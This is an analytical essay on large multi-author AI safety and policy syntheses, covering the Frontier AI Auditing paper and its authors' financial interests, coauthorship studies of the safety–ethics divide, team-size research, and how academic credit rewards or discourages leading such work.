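AVERI, Brundage's new nonprofit, probably paid for much of the work, since five of the authors work there. It announced its founding on the day the paper came out. Kahn reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff and two years of operations. That budget is for the whole organisation, not just the paper, but it may help explain why academics without such backing rarely lead projects like this one.

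### Two state bills and a White House accord

Legislators in Illinois (SB 315) and California (AB 1405) have since considered AI audits. The California bill can't have originated with the paper, because Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025, eleven months earlier. She proposed that AI auditors register with a state agency and that the public be able to report auditors' misconduct. Brundage and colleagues want a similar programme to accredit auditors and hold them accountable, so the idea was evidently circulating before they published.

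On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

These terms resemble the paper's proposals, but they are closer to American company law. After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which made internal controls, independent auditors and the board's audit committee central to financial reporting. A White House lawyer could have taken the terms from that law without having heard of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

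No known document traces either bill or the accord to the paper. A law that used the four levels, or a legislator's report that cited them, would be good evidence of influence. Even then, the paper's effect would be hard to separate from AVERI's, because AVERI can make its case to officials directly.

The accord does show why the levels might be useful. A promise to hire an outside auditor could mean a few weeks of queries to one model or years of access to everything. Without a stated level, neither investors nor the public can tell which they are getting.

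### Who gains from audits

Some of the authors and their employers would benefit if governments and companies took the paper's advice. Seven of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or UL Solutions, which already test AI systems or other products. A single AAL-2 audit, at $1 million or more, would be a large contract for a small organisation. By the paper's estimate, Apollo Research has 15 to 20 staff and METR has 21 to 50.

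The AI Underwriting Company, which insures against AI risks and writes standards for managing them, employs two of the authors. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments buying AI services require leading AI companies to have explicit insurance for AI-related risks, which would enlarge the insurer's market. The AI Underwriting Company has also given money to AVERI because, Brundage told Kahn, it sees audits as a way to check compliance with its standards. Fathom, another of AVERI's funders, employs one of the authors.

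The authors also judge their own employers' work. They count METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits, and three of the authors work at METR. They repeatedly recommend the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, although AVERI, METR and Transluce are founding members of the forum. Both judgements may be right, but a critic could fairly say that insiders are defining the profession in a way that gives them a head start.

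AVERI has tried to limit its own stake. Brundage told Kahn that it is a think tank and isn't interested in conducting audits. It accepts free use of AI models from leading developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's short interview summary, *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). It does take donations from current and former employees of those companies, provided they aren't executives. Some of these donors may own shares in the companies, but their donations would then fund scrutiny that could lower the value of those shares.

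For auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose much stricter rules:

- Lead auditors should own no shares directly in a company they audit.
- Payment should never depend on the result.
- Staff who move between auditing and AI companies should observe a waiting period.
- Audit firms should disclose their financial ties and keep auditing separate from consulting.
- A supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, should inspect their work and be able to withdraw their credentials.

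The authors admit that a common limit on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client will be hard to apply. In other industries, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees is considered a threat to its independence. An auditor that worked only for leading AI companies would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15%, or ten to keep to 10%, and there may not be that many such companies. An accounting firm with thousands of other clients could easily meet the limit, but it would have to hire technical experts.

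The more basic problem is that AI companies choose and often pay the people who test them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry-wide levy could pay instead. They find too little evidence to recommend any of these, but they want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026, before the market grows much further.

All these safeguards would apply to future auditors, not to the people writing the proposal. The paper discloses little by the standard it sets for auditors. The acknowledgements thank Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, for his feedback, but don't mention that he is also one of AVERI's funders. A short statement of interests would have been easy to add.

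The interests of Brundage and colleagues are a reason to be careful with the paper's claims about how much auditing the world needs and who should have to buy it, but less of a reason to distrust the levels, which restrict what auditors may claim. They concede, for example, that AAL-1 work wouldn't qualify as an audit under some other professions' standards, even though several of their employers do that kind of work today.

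## How divided the research is, and whether larger teams do better

Joining accounting, security and AI research in one paper helps most if people in those fields would not otherwise have worked together. Researchers have measured this kind of separation between AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers mostly study how to keep capable AI systems reliable and under control, while ethics researchers mostly study harms from systems already in use, such as biased hiring software. Both groups think too little effort goes into preventing harm. If even such closely related groups rarely work together, Brundage's claim about silos is much more believable.

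### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied coauthorship in the two fields. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 216 keywords, such as "corrigibility" for safety and "disparate impact" for ethics. A language model then discarded papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. From these they built a network of 4,564 authors, linking those who had written a paper together and leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set.

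Their main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that are between people in the same community. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work on safety and have all written with one another, which makes three links. Dev, Ema and Farid work on ethics. Ema has written with Dev and Farid, but they have not written with each other, which makes two more links. Chloe and Dev have also written a paper together. Five of the six links are within a community, so overall homophily is 83%. Among links that include a safety researcher, it is three out of four, or 75%, and among those that include an ethics researcher, two out of three, or 67%. The overall figure is higher than either because the link between Chloe and Dev lowers both communities' figures but is counted only once in the total.

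In the real coauthorship network, Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. If authors in two communities of similar size picked their coauthors at random, about half of the links would still stay inside a community, so the baseline for the 83.1% is about 50%.

We can add Gita to this example, who has published on both subjects and has written with Ben, Chloe, Dev and Ema. Homophily stays at 83% if we leave her out of the count, but falls to 70% if we count her as an ethics researcher and to 50% if we count her as belonging to neither community.

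Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of the people in their network as "mixed", meaning people whose papers contain keywords from both lists. The three homophily figures are consistent only if Roytburg and Miller left these people out or assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, the 83% describes fewer than half of the regular authors. However, a researcher can easily be classified as mixed. "Validation" is a safety keyword, so a fairness researcher could qualify by using the word in one abstract.

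Roytburg and Miller also measured how much the two communities depend on a few well-connected people. They traced the shortest chain of coauthors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. In the invented network without Gita, every chain runs through Chloe and Dev. In the real one, 88.1% of the chains run through the 5% of authors with the most links. In the abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute these connections to 5% of *papers*, but in the results they rank authors. The abstract still said "papers" when they published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026.

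That concentration is weak evidence of a divide between safety and ethics in particular, because a few prolific people connect most of this network whatever the labels. When Roytburg and Miller kept every link in place and assigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the top 5% of authors still lay on 86.4% of the chains, almost as many as with the real labels.

Another of their measures shows a real but modest separation. Five steps or fewer along the network connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another given ethics researcher. The separation is also modest in links between papers. When Roytburg and Miller joined papers that share an author, homophily was 71.2%, and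 fewer than half of the links involving a safety paper led to another safety paper. They attribute this to a small number of people who publish in both fields.

Their data also leave out the kind of work that is supposed to bridge the gap. They excluded preprints and journals, and they told the language model to reject surveys with no new contribution to safety or ethics. The network therefore omits *Personhood credentials*, *Frontier AI Auditing* and both of the 2024 lists of open problems. A paper adds a link for every pair of its authors, so *Foundational Challenges*, with 42 authors, would add 861 links, while a typical four-author paper adds six. Including a handful of large syntheses could noticeably lower the measured homophily, even if most of their authors had exchanged only a few comments on a draft.

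### Same topics, little engagement

Researchers can read one another's work without writing papers together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined the topics of 3,555 AI ethics and safety papers and whether they dealt with the other community's concerns. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. The safety papers came from an earlier review and from 35 laboratories and other sources, and they included preprints. Excluding preprints is therefore unlikely to be the only reason Roytburg and Miller found a divide.

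Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model sort the safety and ethics papers by how much they engaged with the other side and how constructively. It classed 95.4% as "disengaged". Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged both sets of concerns but kept them separate, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 mainly attacked the other side. Ethics papers made up 26 of the 32 that attacked the other side, and safety papers made up 38 of the 59 that tried to connect the two sets of concerns.

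The 95.4% is weaker evidence of a divide than it looks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to discuss the tensions between the two fields, but researchers writing a paper on making image recognition more robust have little reason to discuss them. Very few papers in any field compare it with a neighbouring one. Labelling errors could also distort the small categories. When people checked 272 of the labels, they agreed with the model fairly well but far from perfectly. Misclassifying 1% of the disengaged papers would mean 34 errors, more than the number of papers the model labelled confrontational.

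The topics overlap much more than the low rate of engagement suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed the risks and remedies each field studies, then matched every paper to both lists. Even among disengaged papers, 17% of the topics in ethics papers and 28% of those in safety papers came from the other field's list. Both communities write about unreliable benchmarks, systems that nobody can explain, and weak regulation. Their abstracts have also become more alike over the years as safety has moved towards ethics, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound the same.

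Two groups that study the same problems separately can miss how their solutions interact. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that methods for making a language model's output less toxic can also bias the model against marginalised groups. An engineer who measures only toxicity would count such a method as a success. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to study these conflicts systematically and work out who is harmed by them. A synthesis by people from both groups would be a sensible start.

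Large syntheses do sometimes make these connections. Only six of the 163 papers that engaged with the other field discussed how AI systems that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote *Foundational Challenges* on this point, alongside a similar worry from an ethics paper. Kasirzadeh co-wrote *Foundational Challenges*, so she already knew the paper, but it is still an example of a megapaper raising a subject that most specialised papers don't discuss.

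Auditing is another area where a synthesis might fill a gap. Among the papers that tried to connect the fields, 13 of the 38 safety papers discussed public oversight, but only one of the 21 ethics papers did. This is odd, since ethics researchers have been auditing algorithms for years. *Frontier AI Auditing* drew on some of that work, including Deborah Raji's.

Neither study covers most of the boundaries that these syntheses cross. The credentials paper connected cryptographers with AI researchers, and the 2018 report connected machine learning with computer security. Those gaps could be wider or narrower than the one between safety and ethics, where people at least attend some of the same conferences. Researchers could find out by running the same analysis on cryptography and AI conferences.

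### The same names again

If a few well-connected people hold these communities together, the authors who keep turning up in syntheses may be useful connectors, though they may also be a clique. Some pairs of syntheses have five to ten authors in common, and at least four of the 96 people named on the first full International AI Safety Report also co-wrote *Foundational Challenges*. Yoshua Bengio is part of nearly every overlap since 2020.

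These papers share a fairly stable core of authors, but most of the others change from one paper to the next, so the group isn't closed. Most of the people who signed the 2020 report had played no part in the 2018 one, and 41 of the auditing paper's 48 authors had not signed the 2020 report.

New authors don't necessarily come from new communities, though. A core group that always recruits from the same few AI governance organisations would add new names each time but connect few communities. The first International AI Safety Report (2025) did better. Its contributors include Raji, who is best known for exposing biased algorithms, as well as people who worry mainly about losing control of AI. Roytburg and Miller nevertheless cite it as largely neglecting bias and fairness. That criticism is unfair to the 2025 edition, which covered bias, and would fit the 2026 edition better.

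When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most links from the conference network, homophily (the share of links that stay within a community) rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. This gives some idea of what would happen if the core groups stopped working. Nearly a tenth of the remaining links still crossed between the communities, so some researchers evidently collaborate across the divide without one of these well-connected coauthors.

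A stronger test of whether syntheses connect separate research communities would be to check whether their less prominent authors later work together. For example, a lawyer and a security engineer who met through the auditing paper might write something without Brundage, which would show that their connection no longer depended on him. If such pairs never worked together again, hundreds of links in the co-authorship network would mean almost nothing. Nobody seems to have run this test yet, although the author lists are public and the older papers came out several years ago, long enough for such partnerships to form.

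### More authors, more attention

A small team might have more influence than a large one, even if the large team knows more. In *Faster alone vs. further together*, Coles, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) compared teams of different sizes that had responded to the same crises. They analysed 1,537,284 papers about 25 crises and recorded how soon each paper appeared and how often other researchers, news outlets and policy documents mentioned it.

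Solo authors published fastest, but their papers got less of all three kinds of attention. Larger teams had more influence, though each additional author added less than the one before. The pattern varied considerably from crisis to crisis.

A pilot study had suggested something different. For the pilot, Coles and colleagues used about 1.38 million papers on three events: the attacks of 11 September 2001, the COVID-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT. Their best estimates were that mentions in policy documents rose with team size up to 85 authors and then fell, while news mentions peaked at 75 authors and speed at 49. By those estimates, a paper with more than a hundred authors, like Stanford's 2021 report, would have been too big.

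The peaks came from a quadratic curve, which has the form

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*n* + *b*₂*n*²

where *n* is the number of authors and *y* is the outcome. The slope of this curve is *b*₁ + 2*b*₂*n*. When *b*₁ is positive and *b*₂ is negative, the curve rises, flattens and then falls, and it is at its highest where the slope is zero, at *n* = −*b*₁/(2*b*₂).

For news coverage, Coles and colleagues reported *b*₁ as 0.99 and *b*₂ as −0.01, which gives a peak of about 50 authors, not the 75 they stated. The discrepancy comes from rounding. A value printed as −0.01 could be anything from −0.005 to −0.015, so the peak could be anywhere between 33 and 99. They must have calculated the 75 from the unrounded values. Rounding also explains why the printed values for policy documents, 0.42 and −0.002, give a peak of 105 instead of the stated 85.

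A more important reason to distrust the peaks is that a quadratic curve with a negative *b*₂ has to turn down somewhere, whether or not large teams really do worse. Teams of 75 or 85 are very unusual, so there was little evidence of what happens at that size. Coles and colleagues also weighted their analysis so that rare team sizes counted as much as common ones. This keeps the millions of small-team authors from dominating the fit, but it gives a few unusual papers a lot of influence over the right-hand end of the curve.

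Coles and colleagues had predicted that news and policy attention would rise and then fall as teams grew. In the main study, a logarithmic curve, which keeps rising, fitted better. On such a curve, every doubling of the team brings the same gain, so going from 24 authors to 48 helps as much as going from one to two. Scholarly citations had already followed this pattern in the pilot, where each doubling moved a paper up by about 5.5 percentile points, assuming the usual natural logarithm.

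The gains in policy attention were small in absolute terms. A simple linear estimate from the pilot gave 0.02 extra mentions in policy documents for each additional author, so a paper with 48 authors would get about one more mention than a solo paper. An average over more than a million papers is a poor guide to a report written specifically for officials, but it suggests that adding authors won't do much by itself to increase policy attention.

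These results are also mostly about medicine. COVID-19 accounts for about 96% of the pilot papers, and it must dominate the main study too, because all the other candidate events had fewer than 400,000 papers combined in the three years after they occurred. Large teams in medicine often run clinical trials, which doctors and health ministries need, while many solo papers are presumably commentaries. Much of large teams' advantage could therefore come from the kind of work they do rather than from their size. Coles and colleagues compared papers from the same institution, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because a hospital publishes both trials and commentaries.

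Large teams can also attract attention to a paper for reasons unrelated to its quality. Forty authors can each tell their colleagues about it, and each may cite it in later work. Brundage would probably count some of this as a benefit, since he wants authors to publicise a megapaper, but such citations don't show that outsiders learned anything from the synthesis.

The greatest weakness in the case for megapapers is that Coles and colleagues counted people, not disciplines. Forty doctors at forty hospitals count the same as a group of forty that includes lawyers, economists and engineers. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that large teams get more attention, but cannot show whether this is because those teams combine more kinds of knowledge.

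### Small teams and new directions

Lingfei Wu, who worked on the crisis study, also published a result that seems to favour small teams. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (*Nature*, 2019), he, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They found that large teams tended to build on recent ideas, while small teams more often opened up new directions.

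Wu and his colleagues measured this by checking whether later authors who cite a paper also cite its sources. They call a paper disruptive if it changes how people think about a subject, in which case later authors tend to cite it alone. They call it developmental if it adds to an existing line of work, in which case later authors tend to cite its sources as well. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, its sources or both. If 60 cite only the paper, 10 cite both and 30 cite only the sources, the score is (60 − 10)/100, or 0.5. If 10 cite only the paper and 60 cite both, the score is −0.5.

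Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli have since seriously criticised the measure, pointing out that reference lists have grown longer over the decades. The longer a paper's list, the more likely a later author is to cite something on it, which lowers the paper's score however original the paper is. When they reanalysed the data, they found that larger teams had only a very small disadvantage, and that from about eight authors upwards, scores rose slightly with the number of authors.

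This flaw is especially bad for syntheses. Almost any paper on AI risk that cites the second International AI Safety Report will also cite at least one of its 1,451 references, so the report would score as developmental even if it completely changed how governments saw the subject.

A low score would hardly be a failure for most syntheses, since they are supposed to build on existing research and make it easier to use. It would be more of a problem for a paper like the 2018 report, which was meant to start a new subject. Its 26 authors might have been more original as a group of three, though they would probably have reached fewer people. A small team could propose an idea, and a large one could then check it and spread it.

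### How many there are

Nobody maintains a list of large collaborative syntheses in AI policy and safety. The table is a hand count of the best-known candidates from 2018 to October 2026, using Brundage's rough thresholds except the one for disciplines.

| Candidate (hand count) | Authors | Institutions | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018 | 26 | 14 | No, one institution short |
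| *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, 2020 | 59 | About 30 | Yes |
| *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, 2021 | Over 100 | 1 | No |
| *Foundational Challenges*, 2024 | 42 | 23 | Yes |
| *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, 2024 | 33 | 25 | Yes |
| *Personhood credentials*, 2024 | 32 | 22 | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report, first full edition, 2025 | 96, with advisers | Well over 15 | Yes |
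| *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026 | 48 | 26 | Yes |

Six of the eight qualify, and five of those six date from 2024 or later. Counting the 2026 edition of the safety report and the United Nations panel's report as separate entries would raise the number to eight, while counting only papers that researchers started on their own initiative would lower it to five. Brundage treats the report on malicious use as a model of the form, but it narrowly fails his own test, so the thresholds are best treated as rough.

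The list is incomplete. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which Lewis Hammond led in 2025, has more than 40 authors and probably qualifies. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, has 25 authors from several disciplines, but it is only a few pages long and closer to a joint statement. A systematic search would probably find more, particularly in AI ethics and in languages other than English.

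But even a large undercount would leave such works rare. If the true number were sixty, ten times the hand count, it would still be less than 2% of the 3,555 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected, and their collection covers only part of the research on safety and ethics. NeurIPS alone received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, according to Bommasani.

It is harder to say whether there are too few. Bommasani expects and wants fewer ways of synthesising evidence than of producing it, since one good synthesis can cover hundreds of studies, but he thinks there are currently too few reputable ones. The recent increase may mean that authors have begun to fill the gap, or that the whole field has grown.

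The crisis study suggests one way to think about how many megapapers there should be. If attention rises with the logarithm of team size, forty people would probably collect more citations in total by writing ten papers in teams of four than by writing one paper together. On the pilot's figures, a paper with forty authors ranks about 29 percentile points above a solo one, but a paper with four already ranks about 11 points above. Someone who cared only about citations would therefore write very few megapapers. The case for writing more depends on a benefit that ten separate papers could not provide, such as letting an official find the whole argument in one place.

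## How academic careers reward and punish this work

If a forty-author synthesis offers something that ten smaller papers could not, most of the benefit goes to its readers. Brundage thinks the people who write it get too little credit for the effort. He is describing a kind of public-good problem.

### Readers gain and coordinators pay

A free preprint is a public good, because people can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to withhold from anyone who hasn't paid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading a synthesis instead of hunting for the material saves 2,000 people ten hours each, or 20,000 hours in total. If the authors together spent 3,000 hours on the paper, it was well worth writing. But one coordinator may have spent 1,500 of those hours, close to a full working year, and nearly all the benefit went to strangers. Everyone in the field could therefore sensibly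 want the paper to exist but hope that somebody else would lead it.

Ordinary research papers are public goods too, and researchers write millions of them, so being a public good can't fully explain why large syntheses are rare. Universities encourage researchers to write papers by hiring and promoting them for what they publish. These incentives would help explain the shortage of syntheses only if an hour of coordinating earned less credit than an hour of ordinary research. That depends on how colleagues divide the credit for a paper and how highly they rate a synthesis.

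### A year spent two ways

Suppose Maya can spend next year either coordinating a 40-author synthesis or leading two ordinary papers with four authors each. Let *q* be the number of ordinary papers her colleagues think the synthesis is worth. The table uses invented numbers to show how large *q* has to be before the synthesis is better for her career.

| How colleagues divide credit | Maya's credit for two small papers | Maya's credit for the synthesis | *q* at which she breaks even |
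|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 | *q*/40 | 20 |
| Extra for the leader (half of a small paper, a quarter of the synthesis) | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | *q*/4 | 4 |
| Full credit for every author | 2 | *q* | 2 |

If credit is shared equally, the synthesis has to be worth twenty ordinary papers, which seems out of reach. If colleagues recognise who led the work, it has to be worth only four, which a successful synthesis could plausibly manage. These thresholds double if the work takes two years instead of one, because Maya then gives up four small papers. They rise by half if the synthesis has a one-in-three chance of never appearing and the small papers are certain to be published.

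Maya's colleagues may also limit *q*. A hiring committee that counts publications sets it at 1 no matter how many people read the synthesis, so she loses under every rule in the table. A committee that counts only original research may set it at 0. Her decision could therefore depend more on what the committee counts as an achievement than on how many coauthors she has.

The calculation is very different for a contributor. Omar also publishes two four-author papers in a normal year, and he spends two weeks writing a section of Maya's synthesis. With equal shares, two weeks of his usual work earns about 0.02 units, while a fortieth of the synthesis earns him 0.025 units even if *q* is only 1. He comes out slightly ahead under the same rule that requires Maya to produce something worth twenty papers. If every author gets full credit, he comes out far ahead.

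The academic incentive argument explains a shortage of leaders much better than a shortage of authors. That fits the AI papers, where core groups have found dozens of coauthors but the same few people keep leading the projects.

### Who gets the credit at tenure time

The most direct evidence on how coauthors share credit comes from tenure decisions, in which American universities grant or refuse a permanent post after about seven years. In *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work*, Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues (2020) collected the CVs of 613 economists who came up for tenure at 35 leading American departments between 1985 and 2014. They compared economists with similar research records, using journal rankings and citations to measure the quality of their papers.

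Men were about as likely to get tenure whether they wrote alone or with others. Women did as well as men when they wrote mostly alone, but a joint paper helped them less than a solo one. Each additional coauthored paper was associated with a 7.4% rise in the probability of tenure for a man and a 4.7% rise for a woman. Sarsons and colleagues estimate that this difference in credit for joint work accounts for roughly 40% of the gap in tenure rates, which were 73% for men and 52% for women.

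The gap was much smaller for women whose coauthors were also women. This suggests that committees were guessing who had done the work, and guessing in favour of men. Another explanation could be that women contributed less to joint papers, so the researchers ran experiments in which they knew what each person had done. In one, they hired people to take quizzes and paid others to predict how those people would do on later ones. Some predictors saw each person's score, and others saw only the combined score of a pair. When predictors saw only the combined score on a subject that people associate with men, they expected the woman to do worse than the man. In an experiment with human-resources staff, beliefs about men's and women's ability largely explained who got the credit.

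A committee reading a forty-author paper has to guess what each author contributed. Alphabetical order, which economists generally use and the credentials paper mostly follows, makes this harder. The uncertainty probably helps well-known authors and hurts unknown ones. If a doctoral student rewrote half of a paper that Yoshua Bengio also signed, people may still remember it as Bengio's.

But these economists worked in small groups. By the time they came up for tenure, they had published about five joint papers on average, with between four and five different coauthors in total. A committee that gives full credit for a paper by two people may not do so for one by forty. Particle physicists, though, publish with hundreds of coauthors and still get tenure, largely because departments ask senior colleagues what each candidate did. A paper with forty authors need not ruin a career if someone credible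 will explain the candidate's contribution.

The tenure study also shows how a synthesis can go uncounted. In their measure of quality, Sarsons and colleagues gave a rank of zero to any paper in a journal outside economics, and they left book chapters out of their counts. These were measurement choices, and the researchers found similar results when they excluded the outside journals. But a tenure committee that judged candidates the same way would give an economist little credit for an AI policy synthesis, even for leading it.

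Bikard, Murray and Gans (2015), in *Exploring Trade-offs in the Organization of Scientific Work*, argue that scientists deciding whether to collaborate weigh the efficiency of working together against having to divide the credit afterwards. They studied this choice in the yearly research output of 661 MIT faculty scientists over three decades, using the scientists' choices to infer their expectations. If a scientist keeps joining teams that produce fewer papers per person than she could write alone, she presumably expects better papers or more than an equal share of the credit. She may also just like her colleagues or need their equipment, so the inference is far from certain.

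Murray and Gans later summarised this work in *Scientific Teamwork*, an article for the National Bureau of Economic Research. They point out that nobody designs how credit is shared, and that it depends on norms that change over time. They also warn that if every author got full credit, people would team up to multiply the rewards even when they would work better apart. Omar's two weeks are a small example. Some dilution is therefore useful, because a forty-author paper that brought each author as much credit as a solo paper would attract people who had contributed very little.

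### Breadth costs grants and papers

A synthesis also has to cross disciplines, and Australian grant records show that interdisciplinary proposals are less likely to be funded. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals to Australia's main scheme for fundamental research from 2010 to 2014, including those rejected. Applicants chose from 1,238 research fields and stated what percentage of the project belonged to each. The researchers used these percentages to score each proposal from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even spread over very distant fields. They adapted the score from a measure biologists use for species diversity, so biology with art counts as broader than biochemistry with genetics.

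The broader the proposal, the less likely it was to succeed. They fitted the curve

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403*d*))

where *d* is the breadth score and *p* is the probability of funding. This gives a success rate of 20.5% for a proposal in one field and 14.7% for the broadest possible one. Put another way, a specialist would need about five applications for each grant and the broadest applicant almost seven. The pattern held in nearly every field and did not depend on which universities submitted the broad proposals.

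Proposals with more chief investigators did slightly better, but it would take about 13 extra investigators to cancel the penalty for maximum breadth. Megapapers are both large and broad, and this evidence suggests that the breadth, rather than the size, puts funders off.

Bromham and colleagues note that review panels often lack the expertise to judge every part of a broad proposal, but also that broad proposals may be less focused or, on average, worse. If the panels' lack of expertise explains the lower success rate, Australia was funding too little broad research. If the proposals were worse, the lower rate was fair, though just as discouraging for applicants.

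Researchers who get funding for such work seem to publish less. *Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2015, a draft of an article published in 2017) studied almost 900 scientists at research centres and their 32,000 articles. It scored each scientist's work for the variety of disciplines it drew on and how far apart those disciplines were. Scientists with broader work published fewer papers but were cited more.

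Leahey and colleagues also collected unpublished papers and data on how long review took, to check whether hostile reviewers could explain the lower output. Most of the delay came before review. *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey 2017), a summary of the findings, concludes that the largest hurdle is planning, coordinating and doing the research. *Outcomes and Impacts of Interdisciplinary Research*, also by Leahey, describes interviews with 18 scholars who had trained in a second field after getting tenure. The interviews revealed problems with both producing interdisciplinary work and having it evaluated. One interviewee called combining political philosophy with mathematical work "a bit of a stretch of the brain".

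These findings only partly support Brundage's complaint that academics undervalue interdisciplinary skill. Other scientists evidently value broad work, since they cite it more. Syntheses are also rare partly because they take a long time to produce, and they would take a long time even in a university that admired them.

In a large synthesis, most of the burden of working across fields falls on the core group. A cryptographer can write her section without learning much export-control law, but whoever edits the whole text has to understand both. Adding more specialists may even make the editor's job harder, because there are more unfamiliar ideas to connect.

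Leahey and colleagues found that broad work is also "a high-risk, high-reward endeavor", with more citations on average but a wider range of outcomes. A funder who backs fifty such projects can accept that risk because the successes will make up for the failures. An assistant professor comes up for tenure only once, so if she already has a strong record, she has more to lose from a failed synthesis than to gain from a famous one. Someone whose record is too weak for tenure has more reason to take the risk.

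### Reviews take citations from the papers they cite

Academics reward one kind of synthesis, the review article, partly at the expense of the research it covers. McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, examined 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016 to see what happened to a paper after a review cited it. They counted only articles in the *Annual Reviews* journals as reviews. The editors of these journals invite recognised experts to sum up a subject.

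McMahan and McFarland modelled the usual rise and fall of each paper's citations and controlled for how similar it was to papers that reviewers cite, because interest in most papers fades anyway and reviewers tend to choose papers that people are already discussing. A paper with average characteristics got about 11% fewer citations in every year after a review first cited it, and about 30% fewer after a third review. The typical loss was larger among the papers that reviewers actually cited, at nearly 40% for each review. About 30% of reviewed papers gained citations, a few of them dramatically.

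The usual reason for the loss is that later authors cite the review instead. This benefits the people who wrote the review, and is the best evidence here that synthesis earns credit. The twenty papers in Maya's first row also look less daunting, because the median paper in this sample got 0.85 citations a year, so twenty would get 17 a year. A widely read synthesis could easily beat that, although someone with a serious chance of tenure probably writes papers that are cited more than the median.

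A specialist who contributes to a synthesis may lose citations to her own earlier papers. Suppose those papers get 50 citations a year in total and the synthesis cites them all. If it affected them as an *Annual Reviews* article would, she might lose between 5 and 20 citations a year. If the synthesis gets 100 citations a year and her university credits her with all of them, she gains far more than she loses. But if her colleagues divide the credit among forty authors, she gets only 2.5 and her record is worse than if she hadn't contributed. The people who know a subject best have the most to lose, because they have the most papers for a synthesis to cite.

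McMahan and McFarland also studied how reviews change the research area they cover. They identified clusters of papers by checking which ones later authors cite together. Before a review, the papers in an area usually form small, specialised clusters. Afterwards, attention shifts to a handful of papers, many of which had not been central before. Those papers tend to link clusters, and authors begin to use them as shorthand for the whole area.

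This is large-scale evidence for two of the benefits Brundage claims. A synthesis can apparently turn scattered work into a recognised topic, and it can give newcomers an overview. But the review simplifies the field by drawing attention away from most of the research and many of the disputes, so newcomers who rely on it may not realise how much specialists still disagree.

Academia seems to reward synthesis fairly well when a few experts write a compact article about an established field. An invitation to write an *Annual Reviews* article, for example, is an honour in itself because the journals are prestigious. The large collaborative syntheses in AI were longer, had far more authors and often dealt with subjects that were not yet established fields, so they may not have the same effects on careers.

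### Who led the AI syntheses

If tenure committees are the obstacle, we would expect people who don't face them to lead most of the syntheses. Salaries at companies, nonprofits and government bodies don't depend on whether professors approve of a paper, and these employers may value influence on policy more than the number of publications.

The people who have led these papers so far fit this pattern. The credentials paper's corresponding authors all worked at technology companies. Brundage led the 2020 report while at OpenAI and the auditing paper while at a nonprofit. In 2018 he and Shahar Avin were research staff at university centres, outside the usual path to tenure. Doctoral students were first authors on the foundation-models report (Rishi Bommasani) and the two 2024 lists of open problems (Usman Anwar and Anka Reuel). Bengio had been a senior professor for many years before he chaired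 the International AI Safety Report.

None of the first authors was an assistant professor waiting for a tenure decision, the group that should avoid this work if the incentive argument is right. The nearest exception is David Krueger, last author on *Foundational Challenges*, who was an assistant professor at Cambridge. British universities don't have American-style tenure, but they do judge people on their publications.

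Eight papers is a small sample, and there are explanations other than tenure. Doctoral students are the first authors of many AI papers, whatever the subject. Companies employ many of the field's best-known researchers, and nonprofits do much of the research on AI policy. A proper test would compare the leaders of syntheses with the leaders of ordinary papers on the same subjects. Tenure would be a much more convincing explanation if assistant professors led a fifth of the ordinary papers and almost none of the syntheses.

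The doctoral students also complicate this account, since they would soon be looking for jobs, many at universities. They may have judged that being the first name on a well-known paper was worth a year or more of their time. This resembles the middle row of Maya's table, where colleagues give the leader extra credit. A student also gives up less than an assistant professor, because she has more time before anyone makes a final decision about her career.

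Tenure committees evidently didn't stop dozens of academics from contributing to *Foundational Challenges*, but most of them had Omar's choice rather than Maya's.

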